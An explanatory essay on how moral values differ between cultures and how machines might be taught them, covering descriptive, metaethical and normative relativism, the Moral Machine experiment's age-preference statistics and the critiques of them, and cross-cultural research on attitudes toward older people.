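# Moral values that differ between cultures, and how machines can be taught them

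## What it means that right and wrong differ between cultures

Societies disagree about whom one may marry, what children owe their parents and how to treat the dead. Philosophers, historians and anthropologists have long argued about what follows from such disagreement. The question is now also a practical one, because engineers build machines that make moral decisions or advise people who make them. Anyone who wants such a machine to follow "society's principles" must specify which society they mean.

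The Greek historian Herodotus (1920, translated by Alfred Denis Godley) gives an early and much-quoted example of how right and wrong differ between cultures. Darius, king of Persia, asked the Greeks at his court how much money it would take for them to eat their fathers' dead bodies. They said no amount would be enough. With the Greeks listening through interpreters, he then asked some Callatiae, an Indian people who Herodotus says ate their parents, what would make them willing to burn their dead fathers. The Callatiae cried out and told him not to speak of such a horrid act.

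Herodotus tells the story to make a point about conviction. He has just argued that Cambyses, an earlier Persian king, must have been insane, because he mocked religion and custom. Any nation invited to pick the best customs in the world would examine them all and pick its own, so only a madman would laugh at such things. He ends with a line of the poet Pindar, that custom is lord of all. (Pindar may have meant something harsher. According to a note in another English translation of Herodotus' *History*, the Greek word *nomos* in that poem means the natural law by which the strong prevail over the weak.)

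Darius asked each group what payment would persuade them to give up their own funeral custom for the other group's. He did not ask them to describe their funerals or to say whether the other group's were wrong. He could learn from their answers how firmly each group held its rule, but very little about why they held it and nothing about whether either group was right.

### Three kinds of relativism

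People have drawn several different claims from stories like this one, and three of them go by the name of relativism.

*Descriptive relativism* is the empirical claim that societies differ in their basic moral values. Writers state it in weaker and stronger forms. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* requires only that moral beliefs and practices vary between cultures, which hardly anyone would deny. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004, revised June 2026) also requires that the disagreements be deep, widespread and much more significant than any agreements, and critics dispute this stronger claim.

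Shelly Kagan, in the chapter "Relativism" of *Answering Moral Skepticism*, points out that two societies may show respect in different ways while both accept the same underlying requirement to show it. The Greeks, who burned their dead fathers, and the Callatiae, who ate theirs, may well both have believed they were honouring the dead. If so, they shared a basic value despite their different funeral customs. Herodotus does not report their reasons, so his story alone cannot establish descriptive relativism in any interesting sense, which would require a difference in basic values.

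*Metaethical relativism* is the claim that moral judgments are true or false only relative to the standards of some society or group. It leaves open which acts are right. A metaethical relativist can hold that "it is wrong to burn one's father" is true among the Callatiae and false among the Greeks, much as "it is raining" can be true in one town and false in the next. This goes further than the view that duties depend on circumstances. Someone who believes in one morality for everybody can also accept that a person who has made a promise has a duty that others lack.

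Anyone who claims that right and wrong differ between cultures must also say whose standards count. Kagan distinguishes a membership version of the claim, in which a traveller should obey the code of the society he belongs to, from a location version, in which he should obey the code of the place he is visiting. The membership version still leaves unclear which code applies, since one person may belong to several groups with different codes, such as Americans, Hindus and the Mob. Kagan does not think the relativist's answer to this is at all obvious, and he leaves the question open.

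*Normative relativism* is the claim that people ought to tolerate, or not interfere with, moral practices that differ from their own. It is a moral demand and competes with other moral demands. Some definitions are stricter, such as the one in *Moral relativism* (Wong, 1998), which bans passing judgment as well as interfering. Tolerance as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it is compatible with disapproval, so Darius could have found both funerals revolting and still have been tolerant, as long as he left both peoples alone.

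Anthropologists add to the confusion by also using "relativism" for a rule of method. Tilley (2000), in *Cultural Relativism*, notes that present-day anthropologists seldom mean an ethical view by "cultural relativism". Often they mean that researchers must study a custom in the context of its culture, which researchers can do without accepting any of the claims above.

It is easy to assume that one of these claims follows from another. In *The Challenge of Cultural Relativism*, Rachels and Rachels (2019) list five claims that cultural relativists have emphasized, from the observation that societies have different moral codes to the demand that we always be tolerant. In an earlier edition, they call the five independent of one another, meaning that some may be true while others are false. The same holds for descriptive, metaethical and normative relativism, as one can check by imagining Darius'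 court a little differently.

Rachels and Rachels argue that even if the Greeks and the Callatiae fundamentally disagree, their disagreement doesn't show whether there is a correct answer, because one or both may be mistaken. Some societies have believed that the earth is flat, but nobody concludes from this that geography has no facts. So descriptive relativism does not entail metaethical relativism. To infer the second from the first, a relativist needs a further premise, usually that reason cannot settle the disagreement, and philosophers dispute that premise.

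If every people on earth burned its dead and agreed about everything else, descriptive relativism would be false, but metaethical relativism could still be true. Its defender would say that burning is right because the shared code requires it, and that it would have been wrong under a different code. Kagan makes the same point, that if all actual societies happened to accept one code, they could still have accepted another.

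Tolerance does not follow from either claim. The fact that two peoples disagree does not settle how to treat them, and a king could respond to it by protecting both customs or by banning both. Many people feel that metaethical relativism must lead to tolerance, but if every moral judgment is true only relative to some society's standards, then so is the judgment that people ought to be tolerant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this judgment may be true in some societies and false in others. By the relativist's own account, a people whose code commanded it to convert its neighbours by force would be right to do so.

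Rachels and Rachels test this on the German invasion of Poland in 1939. They suggest the relativist could reply that Polish norms bound the soldiers once they had crossed the border, and that those norms prohibited slaughtering innocent Poles. This reply works only on the location version. On the membership version, which Kagan suspects most people have in mind when the issue is morality rather than etiquette, the soldiers were still bound by their own code.

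Normative relativism also does not entail either of the others. A person can believe that some moral truths hold for everyone and that tolerance is one of them, as philosophers in the liberal tradition of Locke and Mill have done. A duty to leave alone people whose practices differ from one's own can also hold even if nobody's practices do differ. Psychologists have found some correlation between accepting relativism and being tolerant, which may help explain why the two seem to belong together, but this doesn't show that one logically follows from the other.

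If people in two countries answer a survey of moral opinion differently, the survey is at most evidence for descriptive relativism. Anyone who concludes from this that each country's machines should follow that country's answers is adding a moral assumption, which they should defend separately.

### Norms, values and machine ethics

A *moral norm* is a rule that members of a society hold each other to, such as giving way to elders. A *moral value* is something a person or society treats as worth protecting or pursuing, such as loyalty or equality. The Greeks whom Darius questioned had a norm of burning their dead, and the value behind it may have been honouring one's father. The same value can lead to opposite norms. Two societies can also share values but clash because they rank them differently, which David Wong, a defender of moderate relativism, thinks is common.

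Norms are easier to observe than values. Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, describes in Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015) how children learn them. Infants notice what people regularly do, and later they watch what happens when somebody does otherwise. They learn from a severe reaction that a rule is strict, and from a mild one that it is only a habit of convenience. By this test, the outcry of the Callatiae marks a very strict rule. Children can't learn by watching when a norm consists of everyone not doing something, or when they have never been in the situation, so they then depend on other people to show or tell them. Malle proposes that robots could learn in both ways, though he expects them to find it much harder to gauge how strongly people react to a violation than to detect what people regularly do.

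*Machine ethics* is the study of how to make machines act on moral principles. EPFL, the Swiss technical university, traces the term to a 1987 magazine article by Mitchell Waldrop, who argued that intelligent machines "will embody values, assumptions, and purposes" whether or not their programmers intend it. If he is right, a machine will favour some outcomes over others even if its designer leaves ethics out of the specification. Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, argued for machines that represent ethical principles explicitly, and described one that had worked out such a principle for itself within a limited domain.

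A designer can teach a machine principles by writing rules for it, by showing it examples of behaviour, or by having people judge its answers and training it towards the ones they prefer. Somebody has to write the rules and decide which takes priority when two conflict. Examples of behaviour come from particular places and times, and the people who rate a machine's answers are influenced by their own upbringing.

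Material used to teach machines morality can favor some cultures even when it looks neutral. Malle's Robohub article suggests feeding robots "the human library of film and television", with people helping to sort what the robot sees, but some countries' film-makers have contributed far more to that library than others. The machine that Anderson and Anderson describe learned from examples of *correct* ethical judgments, so someone had already decided which judgments were correct. *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, in Philosophy Now, explains a procedure of this kind that machine-ethics researchers took from the philosopher John Rawls: generalize from intuitions about particular cases, test the result on further cases, and repeat until the principle agrees with intuition. A Greek and a Callatian who each followed it carefully could reach different principles.

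Malle considers it obvious that a robot should learn the norms of its community, as a newborn child does. That is plausible for the machine he has in mind, a care robot that works only in one home for the elderly. It is less helpful for a language model that answers people in many countries, and even a single care home may have residents and staff who grew up with different rules about age.

### One young person and one old

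One of the opening questions in the Robohub article is whether a rescue robot should follow a child's faint cry from the rubble of an earthquake or an older adult's. In the simplest form of this case, a machine can save only one of two people, one young and one old. It has the same chance of success with either, and no other information that distinguishes them. The person it doesn't try to save will die. The Moral Machine experiment, an online survey about whom a driverless car should spare, presented choices of this kind to people in many countries.

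Here the ideal of youth and strength conflicts with the ideal of wisdom and age. According to the first, young people have more years ahead, and strong people can work, protect others and rebuild. According to the second, old people have experience and judgment that nobody acquires quickly, and younger generations owe them gratitude.

Each ideal combines two traits that do not always occur together. Some young people are frail and some old people are vigorous, so a machine built to favour the strong would sometimes choose differently from one built to favour the young. Age and wisdom do not always go together either. People may also hold the same ideal for different reasons. They may want to save a young person because she has more life to lose or because she will be more useful to everyone else, and an old person out of respect or because the community needs what he knows. People who agree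 on whom to save, but for different reasons, would disagree once the details changed. A designer could also have the machine ignore age and draw lots, but that is a moral principle too, and some people would reject it.

Kagan's puzzle about the traveller becomes a practical problem if a rescue robot built in one country is used after an earthquake in another. The robot might follow the norms of its makers, of the country where it is working, or of the people trapped under the rubble, who may be foreigners there themselves.

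Anyone who wants the machine to act on society's principles in this case must first measure what people in different societies think is right. If the answers differ, they must find out whether the cause is different values, different beliefs about the facts, or the wording of the question. If the values do differ, they must decide what a designer may do given that difference. The robot can go to only one of the two voices, so someone must then choose a rule for turning many conflicting answers into one decision. Engineers must train the machine to follow that rule. Finally, someone must test whose values the machine has learned, because they may not be the intended ones.

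## Measuring what a society holds right

Researchers can find out what a society holds right by asking its members about their values, giving them dilemmas, living among them or watching what they do. These methods can give different results even for a single person. A woman in Osaka might agree on a questionnaire that all lives have equal worth, choose the child when an experimenter asks her whether to save a child or an old man, and give an old man her seat on the train home. She could be sincere each time, but if an engineer programmed a rescue robot from only one of these observations, the robot's priorities would depend on which one the engineer used.

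### Asking people about their values

An international network of social scientists has run the World Values Survey in waves since 1981. Interviewers question a sample of adults in each country about religion, family, work, politics and trust. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used the answers to draw a two-axis map of the world's cultures.

One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. People near the traditional end tend to say that God is very important in their lives, that children should learn obedience, that abortion is never justified and that they are very proud of their nation. People near the secular-rational end are less likely to say these things. The other axis runs from survival to self-expression values. People near the survival end put economic and physical security first and are wary of outsiders. Those near the self-expression end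 care more about having a say in decisions, accept homosexuality more readily and trust strangers more.

A country's position on the map averages its people's answers, and each axis combines attitudes that do not always go together. Japan, China and South Korea lie towards the secular-rational end, even though the traditional end also represents deference to parents. Their positions therefore do not show what people there think they owe to old people.

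The Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2, which the psychologist Mohammad Atari and colleagues published in 2023, deals with morality more directly. Respondents rate 36 statements by how well each describes them, with six statements for each of six values:

- care, or sparing others harm and suffering
- equality, or giving everyone the same treatment and the same share
- proportionality, or rewarding people according to what they contribute
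- loyalty, or standing by one's own group
- authority, or respecting legitimate superiors and traditions
- purity, or keeping body and soul free from contamination

An earlier version had a single value, fairness, instead of equality and proportionality. People who want equal shares and people who want earned shares both call what they want fair, so one fairness score mixed two different views.

These scores do not translate easily into a decision about the two people under the rubble. Someone who scores high on authority may lean towards the old person, and someone who scores high on equality may want the robot to draw lots. Proportionality could be a reason to choose the old person for what he has already contributed or the young one for what she will contribute. Respondents can also endorse all six values, because the questionnaire does not make them give up one for another.

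Comparing scores between countries is risky too. People in some places avoid the ends of a rating scale more than people elsewhere. Many people also judge themselves against their neighbours, so a man who defers to his elders as much as everyone around him may rate himself only moderately respectful, even if a foreigner would find him extremely respectful.

### Living among people and watching them

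An ethnographer lives in a community for months or years, learns its language and records what people do and how they explain it. This is the best way to learn people's reasons. An ethnographer among the Callatiae could have found out whether they ate their dead fathers to honour them, which Darius didn't ask. But the work is slow and usually covers only a village or neighbourhood. It also depends heavily on one observer's judgment and doesn't produce numbers for comparing one society with another.

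Behaviour has an advantage over talk because it usually requires some sacrifice. Someone who gives up a seat, for example, has to stand. However, people also act from habit, fear of punishment or because the law leaves them no choice, so an observer can mistake obedience for conviction. Some choices are also too rare to observe. Rescuers seldom have to choose between saving one young person and one old person, and when they do, no researcher is there to record it. To find out what thousands of people would do in such a case, researchers have to invent one and ask them.

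### The Moral Machine experiment

*The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories about what a driverless car should do when its brakes fail and somebody is going to die. Visitors made these decisions on a website that the team opened in English in June 2016 and later translated into nine other languages. The site spread widely online.

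In each dilemma the visitor sees one picture of what happens if the car stays on course and another of what happens if it swerves, and clicks on the outcome she prefers. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models simulate human behaviour, reproduces an example. If the car stays on course, it kills a woman, a boy and a girl on a pedestrian crossing. If it swerves, it hits a concrete barrier, killing the woman, elderly man and elderly woman inside.

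A visitor who makes the car swerve may want to save the children because they are young. She may also think that passengers should bear the risks of their own car, whatever anybody's age. One click can't separate these motives, so Awad and colleagues varied nine attributes at once and worked out the influence of each from a great many answers. Six of the nine concern who is in danger:

- humans or pets
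- more characters or fewer
- women or men
- younger or older people
- fit or less fit people
- people of higher or lower social status

The other three attributes concern the situation: whether the characters are passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, and whether the car must swerve to spare them. A session has 13 dilemmas, two for each of the first six attributes and one that is entirely random. The program picks the situation at random for each dilemma, which makes about 26 million dilemmas possible, not counting the entirely random ones.

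In the dilemmas about age, the two sides have the same number of people, from one to five. Each person on one side has an older counterpart of the same gender on the other. The characters are children, adults or elderly people, so "young" in the results means *younger*. A girl may be matched with a woman, or a man with an elderly man, as well as a child with an elderly person.

Every dilemma is a *forced choice*, meaning that respondents must pick one of two outcomes and cannot answer "treat them equally". The dilemmas also leave out the uncertainty and personal ties that matter in a real rescue. Respondents know for certain how old everyone is and who will die. The characters are all strangers to them, whereas many of the duties people feel towards the old are to their own parents and grandparents.

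### What the number for age means

The result for each attribute is an *average marginal component effect* (AMCE), which is how much that attribute, such as being young, changes the probability of being spared, averaged over all the other attributes.

Suppose the people in the dilemmas differ only in age and in whether they are pedestrians or passengers. Respondents spare young pedestrians over old passengers in 80% of dilemmas, and young passengers over old pedestrians in 66%. Old passengers then survive in 20% of cases and old pedestrians in 34%. Among pedestrians, being young instead of old raises the chance of survival from 34% to 80%, a gain of 46 percentage points. Among passengers, it raises the chance from 20% to 66%, which is also 46 points. The AMCE for being young is the average of the two gains, 0.46. The same answers give an AMCE of 0.14 for being a pedestrian, because pedestrians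 survive 14 points more often than passengers among both the young (80% against 66%) and the old (34% against 20%).

In the real data, the worldwide AMCE for being young is 0.49. One side in every age dilemma is younger, and the respondent spares exactly one side. If respondents spare the younger side with probability *p*, they spare the older side with probability 1 − *p*, so

AMCE = *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1.

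Setting this equal to 0.49 gives *p* = 0.745, so respondents spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time when it faced an older one. An AMCE of 0.40 would mean 70%, and an AMCE of 0 would mean 50%, in which case age made no difference.

Awad and colleagues found that the preference for sparing the young was one of the three strongest, along with the preferences for sparing humans over pets and more lives over fewer. They also compared single characters with an ordinary adult man or woman. Respondents were most likely to spare a baby in a stroller, followed by a girl, a boy and a pregnant woman. Old men and old women ranked near the bottom, above only the criminal among the human characters.

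The 74.5% figure is the share of decisions that spared the young, so it doesn't show how many people hold each view. It could result from everyone sparing the young in roughly three dilemmas out of four, or from 49% of respondents always sparing the young while the other 51% ignored age and so chose each side half the time (0.49 + 0.51 × 0.5 = 0.745). The AMCE is the same for both societies, but a designer might want to treat them very differently, since in the second a small majority thinks age should not count at all.

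The size of an AMCE also depends on which dilemmas the researchers include. The main analysis of age uses only dilemmas that set younger people against older ones. Awad and colleagues expect that the effect would be half as large if they gave equal weight to dilemmas with the same kind of people on both sides, since those give no way to favour the young. It is therefore safest to compare a number such as 0.49 with numbers from the same design. Some researchers now make that comparison between humans and machines. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) scores each model by how far its AMCEs are from the human ones.

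The experiment gives much weaker support for the ideal of strength than for the ideal of youth. Its closest measure of strength is fitness, tested in dilemmas that set athletes against ordinary adults or large people, and ordinary adults against large people. Respondents favoured the fitter side, but judging from the charts in the supplement, the AMCEs of most countries lie between about 0.05 and 0.25. By the formula above, people there spared the fitter side in roughly 53% to 63% of dilemmas. An athletic build is also only a rough indicator of the strength needed to protect others or rebuild after an earthquake.

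### Three groups of countries

Awad and colleagues located visitors by their internet address, so a Pakistani playing in Berlin counted toward Germany's results. They computed all nine AMCEs for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and converted each AMCE into a z-score, the number of standard deviations a country lies above or below the average country. A clustering program started with each country as its own group and repeatedly merged the two groups whose merger least increased the variation within groups, until all the countries were joined in a single tree.

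The tree has three main branches. The Western branch contains North America and many European countries. The Eastern branch includes Japan and Taiwan but also Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern branch consists of Latin American countries, France and some places with French influence. Nearly the same groups appeared when the researchers used only answers from people who hadn't opened the written descriptions, so language probably doesn't explain them.

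These groups partly match those that other researchers have found by other methods. When Awad and colleagues cut the tree into nine clusters and compared them with the nine cultural groups on Inglehart and Welzel's map, about 59% of countries fell into a cluster in which their own cultural group was the largest, a much higher share than random groupings produced. They also found that the more a country's answers to the World Values Survey differed from American answers, the more its Moral Machine answers tended to differ from American ones, with a correlation of 0.49 across 72 countries.

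The names of the branches are only rough labels. The division into nine groups puts Vietnam with the United Kingdom and the United States, and the Eastern branch combines Confucian and Islamic countries, which are far apart on Inglehart and Welzel's map.

The preference for saving the young is strongest in the Southern cluster and much weaker in the Eastern cluster than in the other two. Many readers took this to mean that people in the East would rather save the old. Quartz's *The East and West have very different ideas on who to save*, which appeared within days of the study, reported that Eastern countries "were more likely to prefer saving older people over saving the young". It cited their ranks among 117 countries for sparing the young, with India 99th, Japan 103rd, South Korea 110th and China 115th.

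These ranks don't support that conclusion, because a country can come 115th out of 117 for sparing the young even if people there still choose to spare them most of the time. The z-scores can be misread in the same way. A negative z-score for age means that a country's preference for the young is weaker than average, but the average preference is strong, so the country's own preference can still be well above zero.

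Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, checked the scores for 117 countries on the Moral Machine's public website against the open data. They report that every one of these countries has a net preference for sparing the young. The website rescales the average marginal component effects (AMCEs) so that the country with the weakest preference scores 0 and the country with the strongest scores 1. A score of 0 therefore means the weakest preference for the young of any country, not indifference.

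Converting the scores back into shares of dilemmas shows what they mean in practice. In the charts of Awad and colleagues, countries' AMCEs for sparing the young range from roughly 0.4 to 0.6. If these values are the two ends of the scale, the four countries that Ng and Kasneci studied have approximately the following shares.

| Country | Rescaled score for sparing the young | Share of age dilemmas in which respondents spare the younger side (estimate) |
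|---|---|---|
| China | 0.10 | 71% |
| Japan | 0.28 | 73% |
| United States | 0.63 | 76% |
| Mexico | 0.68 | 77% |

The figures in the last column were read off a chart, so the true gaps may be a few points wider. Even so, the difference between China and the United States is small compared with the disagreement within each country. About a quarter of American decisions and somewhat more than a quarter of Chinese ones spared the older side. In both countries, a car that always spared the young would go against a large minority of decisions, though it would match more of them than a car that always spared the old.

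Awad and colleagues connect the differences between countries with individualism. Across the 87 countries they chart, respondents in more individualistic countries tend to favour the young more strongly, with a rank correlation of 0.43. They suggest that collectivistic cultures emphasise respect for older people in the community. That is plausible, but they say they don't try to identify causes. A correlation of 0.43 means that individualism accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in the countries' ranks. The measure of individualism also comes from the psychologist Geert Hofstede's surveys, mostly of IBM employees. A pattern among countries also need not hold among the people within any one of them.

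### Letting people choose equal treatment

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that the Moral Machine makes people seem to favor inequality more than they do. If researchers ask only whether a car should kill men or women, they can't easily discover that most people want the car to ignore gender. Bigman and Gray illustrate this with attributes the website left out, such as race. If the website had forced visitors to choose between black and white people, the totals might well have shown a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants racist cars.

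They tested the objection on 2,352 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, in samples that roughly matched each country's population in age, gender and ethnicity. They asked about general policies, one attribute at a time, instead of showing accidents. About half the participants had to say whether driverless cars should save children and kill elderly people or the reverse. Their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's global results, a useful replication because the method was simpler and the sample much less self-selected. The other participants could also answer that cars should treat the lives of children and elderly people equally, and about 80% of them did. Even more preferred equal treatment for men and women, with 97.9% choosing it when they could, whereas 87.7% of those who had to choose between the two saved women.

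In their reply, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), blamed part of this on wording. The first two options both contain the word "kill", while the third speaks only of treating lives equally. One could describe the third option just as accurately by saying that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", and fewer people would probably choose it. Bigman and Gray had anticipated the problem. In a second study, of 843 Americans, they reworded the third option so that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most people still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). But as Awad and colleagues point out, the new wording lowered support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. (The printed reply has "by 16 percentage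 points to 27%", apparently an editing slip.)

The exact figure of 80% depends on the wording, though a change in wording alone probably wouldn't turn the majority into a minority. The figure also comes from two Western countries, so it can't show whether people in China or Mexico would choose equality as often. Bigman and Gray acknowledge that preferences may vary across cultures.

Awad and colleagues also published data that they had held back. After a session, visitors could open a page with a slider for each of the nine attributes. The slider for age ran from a baby to an elderly person, and visitors who wanted equal treatment could leave it in the middle. Among 585,531 users, the middle was the most common position for fitness and gender but not for age, where answers leaned clearly towards the young. People who had favoured executives over the homeless in the dilemmas set the slider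 for social status to equality.

The result for status shows that visitors did use the middle of the slider when they wanted equality, even where this contradicted their earlier choices. This makes it less likely that the forced choice created their preference for the young. But the program initially placed each slider where the visitor's own answers suggested it should be, so someone who had just spared several children would find the age slider already on the children's side. To allow for this, Awad and colleagues looked separately at people who had moved the slider in question and found the same pattern, though these people may still have stopped too close to where it began. The middle also had no label, so some visitors may not have realized that it meant equal treatment.

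Awad and colleagues add that people who wanted a car to ignore age could have ignored it too and decided each dilemma on other grounds. If millions had done so, the effect of age would have disappeared. If 80% of visitors had ignored age, the AMCE for age could not have been higher than 0.20, even if everyone else had always saved the young. It was 0.49, so either far fewer than 80% of visitors wanted equal treatment, or many who would have wanted it as a policy still saved the child when they had to choose.

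The second possibility can be rational, since a person can believe that a car should have no rule about age and also that, if it must have one, it should favour children. One study would then have measured people's first choice and the other their second. Bigman and Gray propose that cars rely on the structure of the situation, such as how many people are on each side, and in a third study 89.9% of 993 Americans preferred such a car to one that also considered personal features. When there is one person on each side and an equal chance of saving either, as under the rubble, counting people doesn't determine whom to save. Equal treatment then means a coin toss or something like it, and neither study measured whether people would accept that.

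### Who answered

People found the Moral Machine for themselves and chose to play. Of those who completed the optional survey about themselves, most were men, most had been to college, and most were in their twenties or thirties. To check whether the young were favoured only because so many respondents were young, Awad and colleagues compared the oldest quarter with the youngest quarter, and both favoured the younger side. But in such a young sample, many people in the oldest quarter are still far from old, so the comparison can't show what people of eighty think.

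The authors also reweighted the American results to match census data. They sorted respondents into 300 groups by age, gender, income and education, then gave more weight to people from underrepresented groups and less to people from overrepresented ones. They left out 20 groups, which made up less than 4% of the census sample, because they had no respondents from them. The direction and order of the effects stayed the same, except for the weak preference between pedestrians and passengers, and the strong effects, including that of age, barely changed.

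This is reassuring about the United States, but it assumes that people who play an online game about driverless cars think like others of the same age, sex, income and education. The correction also stops at age 75, and Awad and colleagues note that one would have to repeat it for each of the other 129 countries. The assumption is probably weaker where fewer people are online, and the site had no version in Hindi, Urdu or Indonesian. The researchers advise policymakers not to treat the data as conclusive evidence of what societies prefer.

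Small samples also make it hard to rank countries. If a country has 101 respondents and each completes one session, it contributes 202 age dilemmas. Even if every answer were independent, the margin of error on the country's AMCE would be about ±0.12, which is more than half the distance between the countries with the weakest and strongest preference for the young. A difference of twenty places between two small countries may therefore be due to chance alone. For countries with many thousands of respondents, chance matters little, and the main doubt is whether those respondents resemble the rest of the population.

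Researchers still use these answers to represent whole countries. In 2026, Ng and Kasneci used them as the standard for judging how robots that run on language models share out help in China, Japan, Mexico and the United States. They defended the choice by arguing that countries' relative positions should change only over generations. That may be right, but they collected no new answers from people to test it.

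## Whether some cultures value youth and others value age

The Moral Machine's Eastern cluster showed a weaker preference for the young, and a common explanation is that Eastern societies honour age while Western societies prize youth. This explanation, which some psychologists call the culture hypothesis, holds that Confucian teaching and collectivism (putting a group's needs before one's own) lead people in the East to think highly of the old. Western individualism supposedly favours independence and novelty, which people associate with the young. If that were true, a designer might have some reason to give a rescue robot different priorities in Seoul and in London.

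"Valuing age" can mean at least five things, though, and a society may do one of them without doing the rest.

### Five ways of valuing age

Respect involves manners and esteem. People show it by greeting an old man first, addressing him politely or giving him a seat.

Authority is the power to decide for other people. *Age Differences in Leadership Positions Across Cultures* distinguishes consultative respect, which means seeking elders' wisdom, from acquiescent respect, which means obeying them and not talking back. A woman who asks her father whether to take a job abroad, listens carefully, then goes against his wishes shows him only consultative respect.

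Care is the money, time and nursing that old people receive. A country can pay generous pensions to old people even if the young dislike them, and a son can look after a mother he resents.

Beliefs about how age affects ability, such as whether people grow wiser or slower to learn, are about facts rather than values. Someone who thinks his grandmother is forgetful may still feel that he owes her everything.

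Priority in rescue is about who should live when not everyone can be saved. A family that never contradicts its grandfather may still want his grandchild to get the last place in a lifeboat, and the grandfather may insist on this himself.

Researchers who compare cultures have mostly studied respect, care and beliefs about ability. They have rarely asked the same people whom they would save, so their findings apply only indirectly to the rescue robot.

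### What people think of the old

*Modern attitudes toward older adults in the aging world* (North and Fiske, 2015) pooled 37 papers that compared Easterners and Westerners directly, with 21,093 participants from 23 countries. The results went against the culture hypothesis, as attitudes towards old people were more negative in the East. The Eastern average was about a third of a standard deviation below the Western one (standardized mean difference −0.31). If attitudes in both regions follow bell curves of the same width, a randomly chosen Westerner has a more positive view than a randomly chosen Easterner about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

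The average hides differences within both regions. Within Asia, attitudes were most negative in East Asia, which has the strongest Confucian tradition. Within the West, they were more negative in the non-English-speaking countries of Europe than in North America and other English-speaking places.

North and Fiske explain the result by rapid population ageing. They found worse attitudes in countries where the population had recently aged quickly, even after controlling for industrialization over the same period. This makes sense if young people resent paying for pensions and care when there are fewer and fewer workers to share the cost. Individualism unexpectedly predicted more positive attitudes, and North and Fiske suggest that collectivist traditions may backfire in societies that age fast. Because the 23 countries they compared also differ in many other ways, they could not show that ageing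 causes the resentment. *Pension Tension* offers some support for their explanation, reporting that competition between generations over resources harms their relations as much in the East as in the West.

Part of the confusion may come from asking people different questions. *Are Asian cultures really less ageist than Western ones?* (Vauclair, Hanke and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 184 students in the United Kingdom and 249 in Taiwan. Some questions were about how most people in their country see those over 70, and others about the students' own attitudes. The table gives some of the average answers, on scales from 1 to 7.

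| What the students rated | United Kingdom | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Most people see the over-70s as competent | 2.79 | 3.76 |
| Most people admire them | 4.41 | 5.06 |
| Most people feel contempt for them | 3.42 | 4.01 |
| The student's own negative feeling towards them | 2.96 | 3.27 |
| The student's own discomfort in their company | 2.30 | 3.65 |

The Taiwanese students thought their society admired old people more, but their own feelings toward old people were less warm. They also had fewer friends over 70 outside their families. A researcher who asked only about society's view of old people's competence would have accepted the culture hypothesis, even though the students' own feelings were evidence against it.

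The pattern has exceptions. The Taiwanese students also thought contempt for old people was more common in their society, which Vauclair and colleagues suggest may reflect a public dispute over the cost of pensions. On two of the personal questions, they viewed old people more favourably than the British students did, giving them a higher social status and seeing them as less of an economic threat. The researchers asked different questions about society's view and the students' own, so they could not directly measure the gap between them.

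The answers about discomfort are hard to interpret. The researchers asked students how comfortable they would be with a 70-year-old as their boss or neighbour, or spending a whole day alone with one. A student who takes respect for elders seriously might dread such a day because he would have to speak carefully throughout, so a high discomfort score may not always indicate prejudice.

In *Perceptions of Aging Across 26 Cultures and Their Culture-Level Associates*, Löckenhoff, De Fruyt and colleagues (2009) questioned 3,435 college students. Students across the 26 cultures widely agreed that people become less attractive with age and less able to learn new things and manage everyday tasks, but gain wisdom, knowledge and respect. Cultures differed more in how students thought society viewed ageing than in how they thought ageing affected the body and mind. The researchers suggest that earlier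 reports of differences between Asian and Western countries may reflect how many old people each country has.

The ideal of age depends on the belief that old people are wise. In *Older adults' trait ratings of three age-groups around the Pacific rim*, Harwood, Giles and colleagues (2001) asked about 600 older people to rate the young, the middle-aged and the old. Contrary to the common contrast between cultures, the Australians thought that wisdom grows with age, while people in mainland China and Hong Kong thought that it declines. Respondents in all five places studied thought the old weaker than the middle-aged. The samples were small groups of educated volunteers, with only 62 people from Hong Kong and a mainland sample from a single city, so the result is weak evidence about China as a whole. It is still some evidence against the assumption that respect for elders in China rests on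 a belief that they are wise.

### Larger and newer surveys

Between 2010 and 2014, the World Values Survey asked people how most of their compatriots view those over 70. *Revisiting Cowgill's Modernisation Theory* (Rudnev and Vauclair, 2024) used about 78,000 of these answers, from 58 countries, to compare the perceived status of people in their seventies with that of people in their forties. The share of the population over 65 accounted for 60% of the variance in this relative status between countries, while national income accounted for 24%. Old people tend to have lower status in countries where they make up more of the population. This may be because a society needs only so much of what they can offer, or because they compete with the young for jobs and public money.

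Culture still made a difference, but the differences did not follow an East-West divide. Old people had a higher status in predominantly Muslim countries than economic development, education, urbanization and ageing would predict, and a lower one in post-communist countries. In East Asian countries, their status was roughly as predicted. Rudnev and Vauclair suggest that religious duties towards parents may protect the status of old people in Muslim countries, and that the collapse of communism made older people's skills and savings worthless.

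Most of the disagreement, however, is among people in the same country. Differences between countries accounted for 14% of the variance in perceived status. *Attitude toward Older Adults*, by Zhang, Xing and colleagues, found even smaller shares in answers from 35 countries to the same survey: 6% for whether most people see the old as friendly and 8% for whether they see them as competent. A country's individualism score predicted neither answer, but people who cared more about helping others and keeping to tradition thought that the old were better regarded.

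Large studies of people's own attitudes conflict. *Cross-Cultural Comparisons in Implicit and Explicit Age Bias* (Ackerman and Chopik, 2021) supports the culture hypothesis. Among 911,982 people from 68 countries, it found less bias against the old in collectivistic countries, both in the attitudes people stated and in their implicit attitudes, which psychologists infer from how quickly people sort words and pictures. Half of the countries had fewer than 430 participants, so many of the national averages are uncertain.

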